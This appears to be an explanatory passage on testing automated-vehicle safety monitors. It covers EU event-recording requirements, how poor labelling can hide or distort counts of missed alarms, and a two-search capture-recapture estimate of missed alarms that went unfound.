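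The records that the European Commission requires are only partly useful for testing a monitor. They include emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and system failures, with the reason where appropriate, but have no separate entry for an ODD exit or a phantom object. Braking for a phantom object might therefore appear as an ordinary emergency manoeuvre. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, so manufacturers need more detailed internal recordings to measure a latency of half a second.

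Poor labels can hide relevant events even when the vehicle recorded them. Tesla, for example, had difficulty identifying crashes that happened in poor visibility. Poor labels can also distort trends. Suppose a fleet has 100 missed alarms in one year and its labels identify 40% of them, so the manufacturer reports 40. The next year there are only 60, but better labels identify 80% of them, so the manufacturer reports 48. The reported number has risen even though the monitor has improved.

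Searching the same data in two ways gives an estimate of how many missed alarms neither search found. Suppose a search for fog labels finds 30 missed alarms, a search for hard braking finds 20, and 12 appear in both. Together the searches found 38. If they are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, so about 12 remain unfound. However, severe events are likely to turn up in both searches, so the true total is probably higher than 50.
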